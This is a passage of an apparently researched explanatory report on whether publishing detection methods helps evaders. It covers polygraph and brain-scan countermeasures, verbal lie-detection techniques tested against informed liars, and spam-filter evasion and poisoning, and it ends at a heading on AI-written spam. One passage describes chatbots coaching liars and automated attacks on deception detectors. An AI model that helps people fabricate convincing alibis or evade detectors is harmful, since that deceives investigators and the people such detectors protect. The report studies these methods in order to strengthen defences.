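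The tiny finger and toe movements used in that countermeasure left traces in the part of the brain that controls movement. Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, therefore tested a purely mental method. They gave 20 students a secret number to conceal among other numbers. In one condition the students only denied knowing it, and in another they also used a technique meant to make the secret number less meaningful and the others more meaningful.

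Average activity in seven brain regions distinguished concealed knowledge from no knowledge with a score of 0.86 on the scale the National Research Council used. The countermeasure reduced the score to 0.71. The students needed only instructions and a 12-trial practice session in the scanner, which is much less preparation than months of training.

A detector that analyzed the whole brain was less accurate, but the countermeasure did not significantly weaken it. Hsu and colleagues suggested that this approach might be more robust. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because a less accurate detector has less accuracy to lose and 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate decline.

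Students using the countermeasure still took longer to respond to the secret number than to the others, just as they did without it. A test that combined reaction times with brain scans might therefore be harder to beat. But the students were not trying to disguise their timing, and people who knew the examiner was measuring it might learn to do so.

### How examiners responded

In the 2001 experiment, Honts and colleagues asked three instructors from the US Department of Defense's polygraph school to identify which participants had used countermeasures. Examiners often say they can spot these, but the instructors' ratings were essentially uncorrelated with what participants reported doing, and the instructors disagreed considerably with one another. They concluded 44 times that somebody had used countermeasures, and 21 of those judgments were about innocent people.

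Instruments were better at detecting some countermeasures. Early research by Honts, Raskin and Kircher suggested that recordings of muscle activity could reveal physical countermeasures, and a 1990 study by Raskin and Kircher gave some support for using movement sensors. The National Research Council accepted that such sensors could detect specific physical countermeasures but considered their general value unproven. It knew of no evidence that examiners could detect mental countermeasures.

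Sensors can help even if they miss mental countermeasures, because they may make physical ones too risky. Liars would then have to rely on mental methods, which seem to work less well against the polygraph. Sensors would be less useful for brain scans, where Hsu and colleagues found that a mental method could work without any telltale movement. The council also thought that countermeasures probably produce their own distinctive patterns of bodily reactions, but researchers had apparently not tried to identify them.

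Other researchers redesigned the test to resist countermeasures. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2004 that covert actions could weaken a concealed information test based on electrical brain activity. Research teams responded with new versions, including one published in 2008 and another in 2013. Mental countermeasures were still a problem for fMRI tests in 2019, when Hsu and colleagues called for ways to defeat or at least detect them before anyone used the tests in practice.

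A testing program can also change how it responds to suspected countermeasures. Krapohl, Dutton and Pruett, writing in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2022), describe a large offender-management program that records "No Opinion" when the charts are unusable, sometimes because examiners suspect countermeasures. The person does not pass, but is not judged deceptive either. They also suggest having a computer read the questions aloud so that the examiner can watch more closely for countermeasures. Their study of 415 tests found that a computer voice did not significantly change the proportion of each verdict, but it did not test whether examiners caught more countermeasures.

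### What honest people risk

Innocent people use countermeasures too, usually because they don't trust the test to clear them. In the 2001 experiment, 46% of innocent participants tried at least one. Their average score was −3.91, on the deceptive side of zero, compared with +4.55 for innocent participants who tried none.

Honts and colleagues concluded that countermeasures harm innocent people who use them. This may be right, but participants chose whether to use them. Those who felt their hearts race at the accusation may have been more likely to use countermeasures, and would have scored worse anyway. The National Research Council thought that honest people might well harm their chances by using countermeasures, but that the evidence could not rule out some of them benefiting.

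An honest person may also get into trouble just because an examiner thinks he used a countermeasure. Several agencies told the National Research Council that they might treat suspected countermeasures like a failed test. In a 1999 Ohio court case, a police polygraph examiner testified that people use countermeasures only to cover deception, which the 2001 results contradict.

The mistake is especially serious in employee screening. Suppose that ten of 10,000 employees are spies, that all ten use countermeasures, and that 5% of the honest employees do too because they fear a false accusation. Even an examiner who could identify countermeasures perfectly would flag about 510 people, and only 2% of them would be spies. The instructors in the 2001 experiment could not identify countermeasures reliably, so their suspicions would be even less useful.

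Publication could make this worse by encouraging honest people to try countermeasures. No innocent participants tried them in the 1988 study, but almost half did in the 2001 study. The two studies differed in other ways, so the change may have nothing to do with websites and manuals. But the National Research Council reported anecdotal evidence that countermeasures were becoming more common in federal screening, and thought that widespread claims that they work might be attracting people who had nothing serious to hide.

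Letting honest people rehearse is generally an advantage, but the polygraph may therefore be an exception. An honest person who practices may react less to the comparison questions and then look more like a liar.

### The effect of believing in the machine

A polygraph can be useful to investigators even when its results are unreliable, because people who expect it to expose them may confess or avoid wrongdoing. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produced confessions more readily than an inert machine the person believed was a polygraph.

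Publishing a detector's error rates can therefore hurt the people who use it, because a guilty person who knows the figures may be less afraid of the test and less likely to confess. The National Research Council worried less about losing deterrence than about officials relaxing other security measures because an employee had passed. It expected that evidence against a test's validity would eventually make the test less effective at producing confessions anyway.

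## Can telling people how they will be judged make their lies easier to spot?

Some interviewers deliberately explain their method to suspects, although polygraph examiners worry about suspects who have read about the test. In 2014, a team of psychologists found that such an explanation led honest people, but not liars, to offer more evidence of their honesty. If that result is reliable, publishing a detector can make it work better.

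Psychologists have tested four well-known methods of judging statements against liars who knew how the methods worked. The results vary widely, mostly because some signs of honesty are much easier to imitate than others.

### A checklist that liars can follow

Criteria-Based Content Analysis is a list of 19 features that its developers expected to find more often in true accounts than in invented ones. The features include a lot of detail, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting something. An assessor reads a transcript and notes which features appear.

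In *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why liars' accounts might lack these features. Some are hard to make up, and liars leave out others that would be easy to make up because they expect them to look bad. For example, a liar may think that admitting a lapse of memory will make him seem evasive.

The second reason disappears once the liar reads the list, because he can then admit a lapse of memory and get credit for it. In 2000, Vrij, Kneller and Mann told liars about several of the criteria, and the liars' statements then sounded much like honest ones. *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2022) reports that experiments published in 2004 and 2006 had the same result.

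### Keeping the evidence back

In the Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. Suppose a camera filmed a man entering an office building on the afternoon someone stole a laptop there. The interviewer asks how he spent the afternoon without mentioning the film. An innocent visitor will probably say he went to the building, since he has no reason to hide it. A thief is more likely to avoid the subject or deny being there, and a denial will contradict the film.

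A thief who has read about this technique may guess that the interviewer is hiding something and admit to the visit. Luke, Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2016. Informed liars disclosed more about their activities than uninformed liars, but less than honest people.

The thief can read the published method and still not know what evidence the interviewer has. He may deny something the film shows, or admit to being at the scene when he didn't need to. As with the concealed information test, investigators can publish the procedure as long as they keep the facts of the case secret.

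### Asking for details that someone could check

A liar needs plenty of detail to sound credible, but any detail might expose him. Jupe, Vrij and colleagues explain in *Fading Lies* that he can get around this by offering details nobody can check, such as what he was thinking about on a walk through an empty park. The Verifiability Approach therefore counts only details an investigator could check, either because an identifiable person was there or because a camera, bank card, phone or computer recorded what happened.

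Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. Half of them learned before writing that the investigator would look at whether their statements could be checked. This warning led honest people, but not liars, to include more checkable details. Among those who were warned, honest people gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars gave 7.0.

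To see why a warning might have this effect, suppose two suspects in the laptop theft both claim they were in a library at the time. Nina really was. At first she says only that she read for a while and had a coffee. When the interviewer explains that he will check her account, she adds that she logged on to a library computer at ten to three, paid for the coffee by card and complained to a librarian about the heating. She hadn't mentioned these things before because she didn't know they mattered, and she risks nothing by mentioning them now.

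Paul, the thief, hears the same warning. He can keep his story vague, but it will look less detailed than Nina's. He can also invent a card payment and a conversation with a librarian, and hope that nobody asks the bank or the librarian. If each invented detail has a 30% chance of failing a check, and the checks are independent, the chance that five of them all pass is 17% (0.7⁵). Nina may misremember something, but if each of her details has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that five of them all pass is 90%.

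### Costly-to-fake cues

Checkable details are a hard-to-fake cue, like the provenance that Forethought relies on. Such a cue is useful only if producing it burdens liars more than honest people. If every suspect had to pay $100 to have his statement notarized, the stamp wouldn't help identify liars, because liars and honest people would pay the same.

Lying may take more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent and remember things that an honest person recalls. It may also be riskier, because an invention can be proven false. Practice or a helpful friend can reduce the effort. Reading about the detector does little to reduce the risk, because it doesn't change the bank records that could contradict the lie.

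The risk depends on whether liars think someone will check. In the usual version of the method, assessors count the details that an investigator could check, but nobody checks them. If Paul names a librarian, his invention counts in his favor just as Nina's true detail counts in hers. An interviewer who never follows up is therefore relying on liars to believe that someone might, and publication could eventually teach them that nobody does.

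Honest people also differ in how many checkable details they can give. Someone who spent the afternoon asleep at home may have nothing to add after the warning. If the warning leads interviewers to expect more of these details from honest people, he will look more suspicious than before.

### How well the result has held up

Among the people who heard the warning in the 2014 experiment, the gap between honest people and liars was 1.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people within each group differ from one another). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen honest statement would contain more checkable details than a randomly chosen lie about 79% of the time.

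Two meta-analyses from 2021, which combined the results of many experiments, found much smaller gaps. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues put the average gap at 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants. They found that the size of the gap depended on whether interviewees were told beforehand that the investigator wanted checkable details. Vrij and Nahari, who helped develop the method, were among the authors.

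The other meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found an average gap of 0.49 across 28 comparisons. The gap was substantially larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which fits the story of Nina and Paul. It was smaller when researchers gave people an incentive to appear credible. This is a bad sign for police work, because guilty suspects have a far stronger incentive than students in a laboratory.

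Both figures average over experiments that mostly came from the method's inventors. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2014 experiment. When that work began, all 13 published reports on the method had at least one of its three inventors as an author. Verschuere had often worked with two of the inventors, but none of the three was an author of the replication.

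The replication took place at the University of Amsterdam with 72 participants. The liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the honest participants spent 15 minutes on ordinary activities around campus. Everyone then heard that the interviewer would check their details, and wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual. Honest people gave 7.2 checkable details on average and liars gave 3.8, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations, which is less than half the original gap. With a gap of this size, a randomly chosen honest statement would contain more checkable details than a randomly chosen lie about 64% of the time. If there were equal numbers of honest people and liars, the best cutoff would classify about 60% of them correctly.

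The Amsterdam replication supports the idea that honest people give more checkable details than liars who know the method. It can't show whether the warning widened that gap, because every participant heard it. The evidence that warning people widens the gap comes mainly from the method's inventors.

The replication also raised doubts about the explanation. If liars hold back because they fear being checked, one might expect checkable details to separate them from honest people better than a count of all details. The count of all details did better both in Amsterdam, with a gap of 0.80, and in the original experiment, with a gap of 1.56. Perhaps honest people just have more to say, and sorting their details into checkable and uncheckable ones adds nothing.

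Fear of being checked could still explain both gaps if it makes liars say less in general. Only 46% of the participants in Amsterdam thought anyone was likely to check their details. Among these 33 people, the gap in checkable details was 0.64, somewhat wider than in the whole group, but the sample is too small for that difference to be strong evidence.

### Liars who read the research

The most direct tests of publication concern a fourth method, the Model Statement. The interviewer asks a person to describe an event, plays a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail, and then repeats the question. The recording shows how much detail the interviewer wants. Honest people and liars both say more after hearing it, but they tend to add different things.

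Vrij's team looks for three cues. Honest people mention more complications, meaning anything that makes the story less simple, such as a hotel that had given away the room. Liars mention more common knowledge details, which anyone could guess without having been there, such as seeing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They also use more self-handicapping strategies, which are reasons for having little to say, such as having slept through the drive.

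These cues all concern the quality of a story, as the criteria in Criteria-Based Content Analysis do, and none depends on evidence. Vrij and colleagues therefore preregistered the prediction that informed liars would be able to imitate honest people.

The 2020 experiment involved 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea. Of these, 97 described a trip they had really made, and 104 described a trip to a city they had never visited. Everyone had up to 20 minutes to prepare on a computer with internet access. Each student then read a text about the Model Statement, a text about the three cues, both texts or neither. The texts came from published articles, so the experiment came close to testing what happens when a liar finds the research online.

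In 2022 the team reported two more experiments that made cheating easier. The first gave 209 students clearer texts, and the text about the cues now ended by stating outright what a convincing story includes and leaves out. The students could take notes into the interview, where they spoke through an interpreter and had time to think while the interpreter talked. The second experiment, with 221 students, took place online during the pandemic and did not use the Model Statement recording. Half of its interviews used an interpreter.

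The table shows the gaps between honest people and liars in standard deviations, averaged over people who had read the texts and people who had not. A positive number means the cue pointed in the expected direction.

| Cue | 2020 | 2022, first | 2022, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Complications | 0.41 (minor), 0.53 (more serious) | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Common knowledge details | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
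| Self-handicapping strategies | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Plausibility, as rated by an assessor | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Sources that someone could check | not measured | not measured | 0.54 |

The 2020 figures cover only what people added after the recording, except for the plausibility figure, which covers the whole interview. The team found no significant sign in any of the three experiments that the texts had narrowed the gaps. It concluded in 2022 that the three cues were "resistant against countermeasures".

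This counts against the idea that only cues tied to evidence still work after they are published. The team offered several explanations. The students may have found academic writing hard to understand. In 2020, only 66% of those who had read about the cues knew that honest people report more complications, compared with 47% of those who had not. Liars may also have disbelieved what they read, because they tend to think that complications make a story sound suspicious. Or they may have understood the advice but been unable to follow it while keeping a false story straight.

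### Did the liars really fail to adapt?

The three experiments were less likely to detect adaptation than their size suggests. Vrij and colleagues argued that their 2020 experiment was large enough to rule out low statistical power. It was large enough to detect the overall gap between honest people and liars, but detecting a change in that gap takes far more people. If reading the text had erased a gap of 0.5, an experiment with 201 people would have had only about a 43% chance of producing a significant result.

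The averages suggest that liars did adapt a little. This table shows how many complications they reported, compared with honest people who had not read about the cues:

| Complications per person | Liars who had not read about the cues | Liars who had | Honest people who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, after the recording | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 2022, first experiment | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 2022, second experiment | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

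Liars who read about the cues reported between 37% and 53% more complications in every experiment. None of these increases is convincing alone, but chance would produce combined differences this large only about 1% of the time, according to a rough calculation that ignores the team's adjustments for preparation and country. Complications are only one of several cues, and singling them out after seeing the results makes the evidence weaker than the 1% suggests. Still, these results are poor evidence that liars learned nothing.

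Honest people who read about the cues also reported more complications, at least in the 2022 experiments. Their average rose from about 6.6 to 8.0 in the first experiment and from 3.1 to 4.2 in the second. When both groups read the text, the gap between them stays about the same, which is why the team's main analysis found no effect. Outside the laboratory, liars are more likely than honest people to study how interviewers will judge them, so it is more realistic to compare liars who have read about the cues with honest people who have not. In the second 2022 experiment, those two groups reported about the same number of complications.

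Vrij and colleagues recognized this problem and made a similar comparison in 2020, using complications as a share of all three cues combined. Compared with honest people who had read nothing, the gap was 0.48 for liars who had also read nothing, 0.26 for liars who had read about the cues, and 0.09 for liars who had read both texts. With about 25 people in each group, these figures are very uncertain, but the gap shrank as liars read more, as one would expect if reading helped them.

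In the same comparison, the combined measures for the whole interview did not differ significantly between informed liars and uninformed honest people. The team counted this against its prediction that liars would adapt, but if liars had adapted successfully, there would be no difference. The small groups could also explain the result, so it is weak evidence either way.

Other cues remained more useful after liars had read about them. The text also said that honest people give more details, but liars who had read it gave no more new details after the recording than other liars did. Honest people's accounts also still seemed more plausible. In the first 2022 experiment, the assessor rated the plausibility of liars who had read about the cues at about 3.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 for honest people who had read nothing. Plausibility may be hard to fake because it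 depends on the whole story, and a liar who adds a missed train has to make the rest of the afternoon fit around it.

The Model Statement therefore doesn't overturn the explanation based on effort. Inventing good complications takes effort, and a student with 20 minutes to prepare may not come up with enough of them, but a liar with more time or clearer instructions might.

### An experiment in which liars bluffed

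The second 2022 experiment had an unexpected result that bears on the Verifiability Approach. When the interviewer finished by asking for ways to check the person's story, liars who had read about the three cues offered an average of 2.1 sources, such as photographs, receipts and witnesses. Liars who had not read about them offered 1.4, and honest people who had not read about them offered 2.8.

The text did not mention such sources. Vrij and colleagues suspected that it had simply made liars feel they needed to do something to appear credible. Half of the difference between uninformed liars and uninformed honest people disappeared, even though the liars could not have produced genuine photographs of a trip they had never made. They could safely offer photographs because nobody asked to see them.

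An interviewer can make such bluffs riskier by asking for the evidence on the spot. Jupe and colleagues tested a milder version of this with 64 liars and 78 honest people, who returned for an interview a week after the mock crime. One group heard nothing about the method. A second heard that the investigator would look for checkable details, and a third also heard that he might ask further questions about those details. The liars who heard either explanation had a week to prepare.

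Jupe and colleagues expected liars to bluff mainly about witnesses, since asking a friend to back up a story is easier than faking a digital record. They found that honest people reported more checkable digital details and sources than liars did. This suggests investigators should give more weight to a claimed card payment than to a friend's name, though the claim is weak evidence until someone checks it.

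### Liars with more at stake and better help

Nearly all of this research used students who had little to lose. In Amsterdam, participants got a chance to win €35 if their statement was convincing and had to write another if it wasn't. Real suspects have far more to lose, so they may lie more carefully, but fear of prison may also make them more reluctant to invent anything the police could disprove.

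Another weakness of the evidence for complications is that Vrij's own team published all 18 samples combined in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021), which found gaps of 0.51 to 0.62. The first independent replication of the Verifiability Approach found a gap less than half as large as before. If the gap for complications shrank as much, the cue would be of little use even against liars who had never heard of it.

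Experienced liars can also describe a real event and change only when it happened, though most of the experiments gave them little chance to do this. If Paul spent Monday afternoon in the library, he can describe that visit and say it happened on Tuesday. The details, complications and people in his account will then be real. In two studies that Leins, Fisher and Ross published in 2013, 67% and 86% of liars based their stories on something they had experienced. Such a story can pass every test of quality, but the time on a card receipt would still expose it.

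Chatbots could make the quality of a story much less useful as a cue. Liars report few complications partly because they have trouble imagining them, and a chatbot can suggest a dozen in seconds. Paul could also give it the published research and have it play the interviewer, correcting his answers until they contained the right mix of details. The liars in the Model Statement experiments had only a text and their own notes.

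*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that automated attacks have already succeeded against software that detects verbal deception, as they have against programs that classify sentiment or review text. Rewriting a statement until it passes a detector is easier than lying in person, because the writer doesn't have to remember the story or answer unexpected questions about it.

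A chatbot helps a suspect less when the investigator checks the story against records that the suspect doesn't control. It can tell Paul what the library café sells and suggest that he complain about the heating, but it can't make the café's bank confirm a payment. An investigator who gets the record directly from the bank also doesn't have to judge whether a receipt from Paul is genuine.

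## What happened when spammers could study spam filters?

A spammer can send a filter thousands of test messages and keep changing the wording until one gets through, whereas a suspect usually has one chance to convince an interviewer. Spammers try to pass mass mailings off as ordinary mail, and many of their messages are fraudulent, though not all spam contains lies.

### A filter that adds up words

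In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) popularized a filter that learns from the user's own mail. He counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and in about 4,000 legitimate ones. His filter used these counts to estimate how likely a new message was to be spam. It caught more than 99.5% of his spam without marking any legitimate message as spam.

Programmers call this a Bayesian filter because it combines the evidence from different words using Bayes' rule. Each word has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in spam divided by how often it appears in honest mail. The simplest version treats the words as independent, so it can multiply their ratios or equivalently add the logarithms. If spam and honest mail are equally common, a sum above zero means the message is more likely to be spam than honest mail.

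Suppose a message contains "refinance" and "lenders", and each word is 20 times likelier in spam. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the message scores 6.0, which corresponds to odds of 400 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer then adds ordinary words that are each twice as likely in honest mail. Each one lowers the score by 0.69. Eight of them leave it at 0.4, and the ninth brings it below zero:

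2 × ln 20 − 9 × ln 2 ≈ 6.0 − 6.2 = −0.2

Graham's filter flagged a message only if it was more than 90% likely to be spam, because losing an honest message is much worse than seeing an unwanted one. That rule protected honest senders but also made evasion easier, since adding six words would be enough to get the spam through.

Graham thought anyone proposing a filter should be able to say how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how it worked. He expected them to struggle, partly because each user's filter would have a different table of words. "Lisp", a programming language, was almost a password for emailing him. One advertisement got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and his friend's name, Morris, but those words would not have helped it reach most other people.

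A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that he was still catching over 99.7% of his spam. Spammers had tried misspelling suspicious words, but this made their emails easier to identify. In his mail, "Viagra" indicated a 98.48% chance of spam and "V1agra" a 99.98% chance, because honest people rarely spell it that way. He thought spammers would do better to rewrite their sales pitches in less suspicious language, but that this would take too much work without AI.

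### How many added words it takes

Most people use a filter that their mail provider trains for everyone, which gives spammers a larger and more uniform target. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the contest as a game in which the spammer knows the filter's entire word table. He gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word he adds, so he can add about 20 words per message before the penalty cancels the gain.

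The team tested this on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spam messages. After the spammer added his words, the filter missed all 481.

The team then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy. For each innocent-looking message, it calculated the probability that a spammer had produced it by disguising an obvious spam message. It missed only 93 of the disguised messages and wrongly flagged no honest ones, while the original filter had wrongly flagged two.

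The recovery depends on the spammer behaving as expected. Because the new filter assumes that he will disguise any message that is worth the effort, it lets some obvious spam through if he doesn't bother. When the team let both sides keep adapting, they never settled on fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so he stopped using them until they looked innocent again, and then he went back to them.

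Real spammers rarely have the whole word table. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well spammers could evade filters without it. They trained a Bayesian filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or honest. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to classify the training messages as accurately as possible.

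A spammer with no access to the filter can look for words that are common in public texts, such as news articles, but rare in spam. If he has an account that the filter protects, he can also send himself test messages. He starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. Because the filter only barely blocks this message, he can test whether another word is useful by adding it and seeing whether the message gets through.

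The table shows how many words the spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

| How the spammer chooses words | Bayesian filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any useful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

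The results also suggest that publishing the filter's word weights would save a spammer more than 60,000 test messages, because he could pick the best words immediately. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps a small provider more than a large one, whose filter is worth testing.

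### Retraining the filter

The only effective defense Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. In their experiment, a spammer who tested for useful words could cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% or 87% for the Bayesian filter, depending on which word list he used, and by over 99% for the maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words. After that, the amount of spam each filter blocked differed by less than 1.5% from the amount it had blocked before the attack.

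The worked example shows why retraining the filter helps. Once the nine added words are as common in spam as in legitimate mail, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no longer affects the score, which returns to 6.0. The spammer then has to find new words, whereas retraining the filter again takes only new examples of his messages.

The experiment did not let the spammer search again after the retraining, so it can't show who would win a longer contest. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A provider whose users report spam has an advantage, because every message that gets through can become a training example.

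But retraining also lets spammers influence what the filter learns. They can fill their messages with ordinary words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. In experiments, Blaine Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed defense that gives little weight to common words and more to words in a particular person's vocabulary that an attacker is unlikely to guess.

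### Spammers who tested against SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, is an example of a detector whose rules are completely public. Its developers publish a list of its tests and scores. One rule matches misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule that matches a message adds to the message's score, and by default the filter classifies the message as spam if the total reaches about five points.

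Spammers tested their messages against SpamAssassin. In 2005, an administrator named Matt Smith reported on a mailing list that a spamming program called Send-Safe came with SpamAssassin built in. Stewart (2007), in *Inside the "Ron Paul" Spam Botnet*, examined Reactor Mailer, software from a server that controlled thousands of infected computers. It let a spammer check a message's SpamAssassin score before sending it. Stern (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, gives an estimate that the software sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak.

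The most detailed evidence comes from *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011), which used data from 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, another large network of infected computers. Each control server ran the spam filter SpamAssassin. The server automatically tested each customer's message against the filter, and the customer could revise the message until it passed.

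It is less clear how much this helped. David Skoll, who replied to Smith on the mailing list, pointed out that a built-in copy could reliably check only the fixed rules. It could not reproduce the word tables a particular installation had learned, or predict whether a blocklist would include the sender. Many installations also used defenses that ignored message content, such as making unfamiliar senders try again later. He concluded that the built-in copy "doesn't actually help spammers all that much".

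Honest senders can use the public rules too, which should reduce false positives. SpamAssassin's *Some Tips on Avoiding False Positives, For Senders* advises them to look up which rules their newsletters trigger, rephrase the offending sentences and avoid tricks such as spacing out the letters of a word.

### Did publication cause spammers to adapt?

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected from 1998 to 2010. New rules generally matched less spam in the years after their release. For example, the share of spam with all-capital subject lines fell from 13% to 1% after SpamAssassin began checking for them.

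The team concluded that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods. That is plausible, but the decline could have other causes. Developers write rules against tricks that are popular at the time, and many of those tricks fall out of use on their own. Developers also adjust the scores before each major release using recent mail from volunteers, as SpamAssassin's *A spam message got through!* explains. A new version would therefore fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer read the rules.

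Some tricks became more common after SpamAssassin started detecting them. For example, the share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Many spammers apparently never adapted. In 2010, about a fifth of spam still belonged to a group that every version of SpamAssassin since 2002 detected fairly well. Dalvi and colleagues' filter could do badly against such spammers because it is designed for spammers who disguise their messages.

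Even if spammers changed their methods because of the filter, they may have reacted only to their messages being blocked, not to the published rules. Measuring the effect of publication would require comparing SpamAssassin with a similar, equally common filter whose rules were secret, which Guerra and colleagues did not do.

Spammers also adapted to secret filters. Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, described in *Spam* (2004) how spammers opened accounts with AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail and sent themselves test messages. He had found the manual for Send-Safe, which explained how to make every copy of a message slightly different to get past AOL's secret filter. The SpamAssassin team had long assumed that spammers used this trick against open-source systems that looked for identical copies, but the manual didn't mention those systems.

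One manual isn't enough evidence that publication made no difference. A local copy of a filter gives instant results and shows which rules a message triggered, while a test account usually shows only whether the message arrived. Publication probably made it easier for spammers to test messages, at least against the fixed rules, but nobody seems to have measured how much extra spam got through as a result. The net effect may have been small. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years as both the filter and spam evolved.

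### What spammers could not reword

Filters also use the reputation of the computer or domain that sends a message, which spammers can't improve by changing a few words. Blocklists identified 46% of the infected computers in Cutwail's network within three hours of their coming online, 75% within six hours and 90% within about 18. Anyone could check these lists, and the infected computers regularly checked whether they were listed. This helped the spammers decide which computers to use, but it did not remove a computer from a list.

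Large mail providers keep more detailed records of senders, including user complaints, and outsiders cannot inspect them. A spammer can test whether a message reaches his own account, but he can't learn before the provider does how many of the next 100,000 recipients will report it.

Spammers could give email providers less to learn from by sending only a few messages, but most need to send enormous numbers. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million. At that rate, 10 million messages produce 150 responses if all of them arrive, and only one or two if filters stop 99%. A spammer can try to make up the difference by sending 100 times as many messages, since each costs almost nothing, but this also gives providers 100 times as many examples to learn from.

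According to Cutwail's records, mail servers accepted about 517 billion of the 1.7 trillion messages it tried to send, or 30%. Invalid addresses caused more of the failures than blocklists did. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought that considerably fewer messages reached inboxes, because many mail programs filter messages again after a server accepts them.

### Publishing who may send

Hiding a filter's signals is one way to stop spammers from imitating honest mail. Another is to use a signal that they can't imitate even when they know exactly how it works. Three public standards do this for the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes how they fit together:

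- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature to a message. Anyone can check it with a key that the domain owner publishes, but only someone with the matching private key can produce it.
- **DMARC** requires the domain that passes either check to match the one in the "From" line, which the recipient sees. It also lets the domain owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail.

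Without DMARC, a scammer could pass the SPF check for his own domain while showing the recipient a bank's address. DMARC prevents this. Even a scammer who has read the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards can't send mail as the bank unless he breaks into its systems or steals its key. Authentication is therefore a hard-to-fake cue, and the standards must be public because every sender and receiver has to follow them.

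The standards identify the sender's domain, but they don't show whether the sender is honest. A scammer can register a domain that resembles a bank's and send messages that pass authentication. Authentication still helps, because a provider can attach complaints to that domain and block it. It also protects the bank's reputation from messages the bank never sent.

For years, providers couldn't insist on the standards because too few organizations used them. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reported DMARC adoption of 4.6% and argued that domain owners needed outside incentives. SPF, the oldest of the three, has spread much further. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

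Google has since given senders a strong incentive to authenticate their mail. In 2022, it began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail users, and the number of unauthenticated messages they received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). Since February 2024, stricter rules have applied to anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and, as TechRadar's *Gmail might finally stop filling your inbox with spam now* reports, keep user complaints below a set threshold.

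Google later announced that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats these figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* and adds that 2.5 million domains began using authentication or DMARC in the first 60 days of that year. This rapid growth is good evidence that the requirements changed what senders did.

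The drop in unauthenticated messages is weaker evidence that people received less fraud. The number also falls when an honest company sets up DKIM or a spammer authenticates his own domain, and neither reduces spam. A better measure would be how often scammers reached Gmail users before and after the change, compared with users of a provider that had not introduced the requirements.

### Spam written by AI

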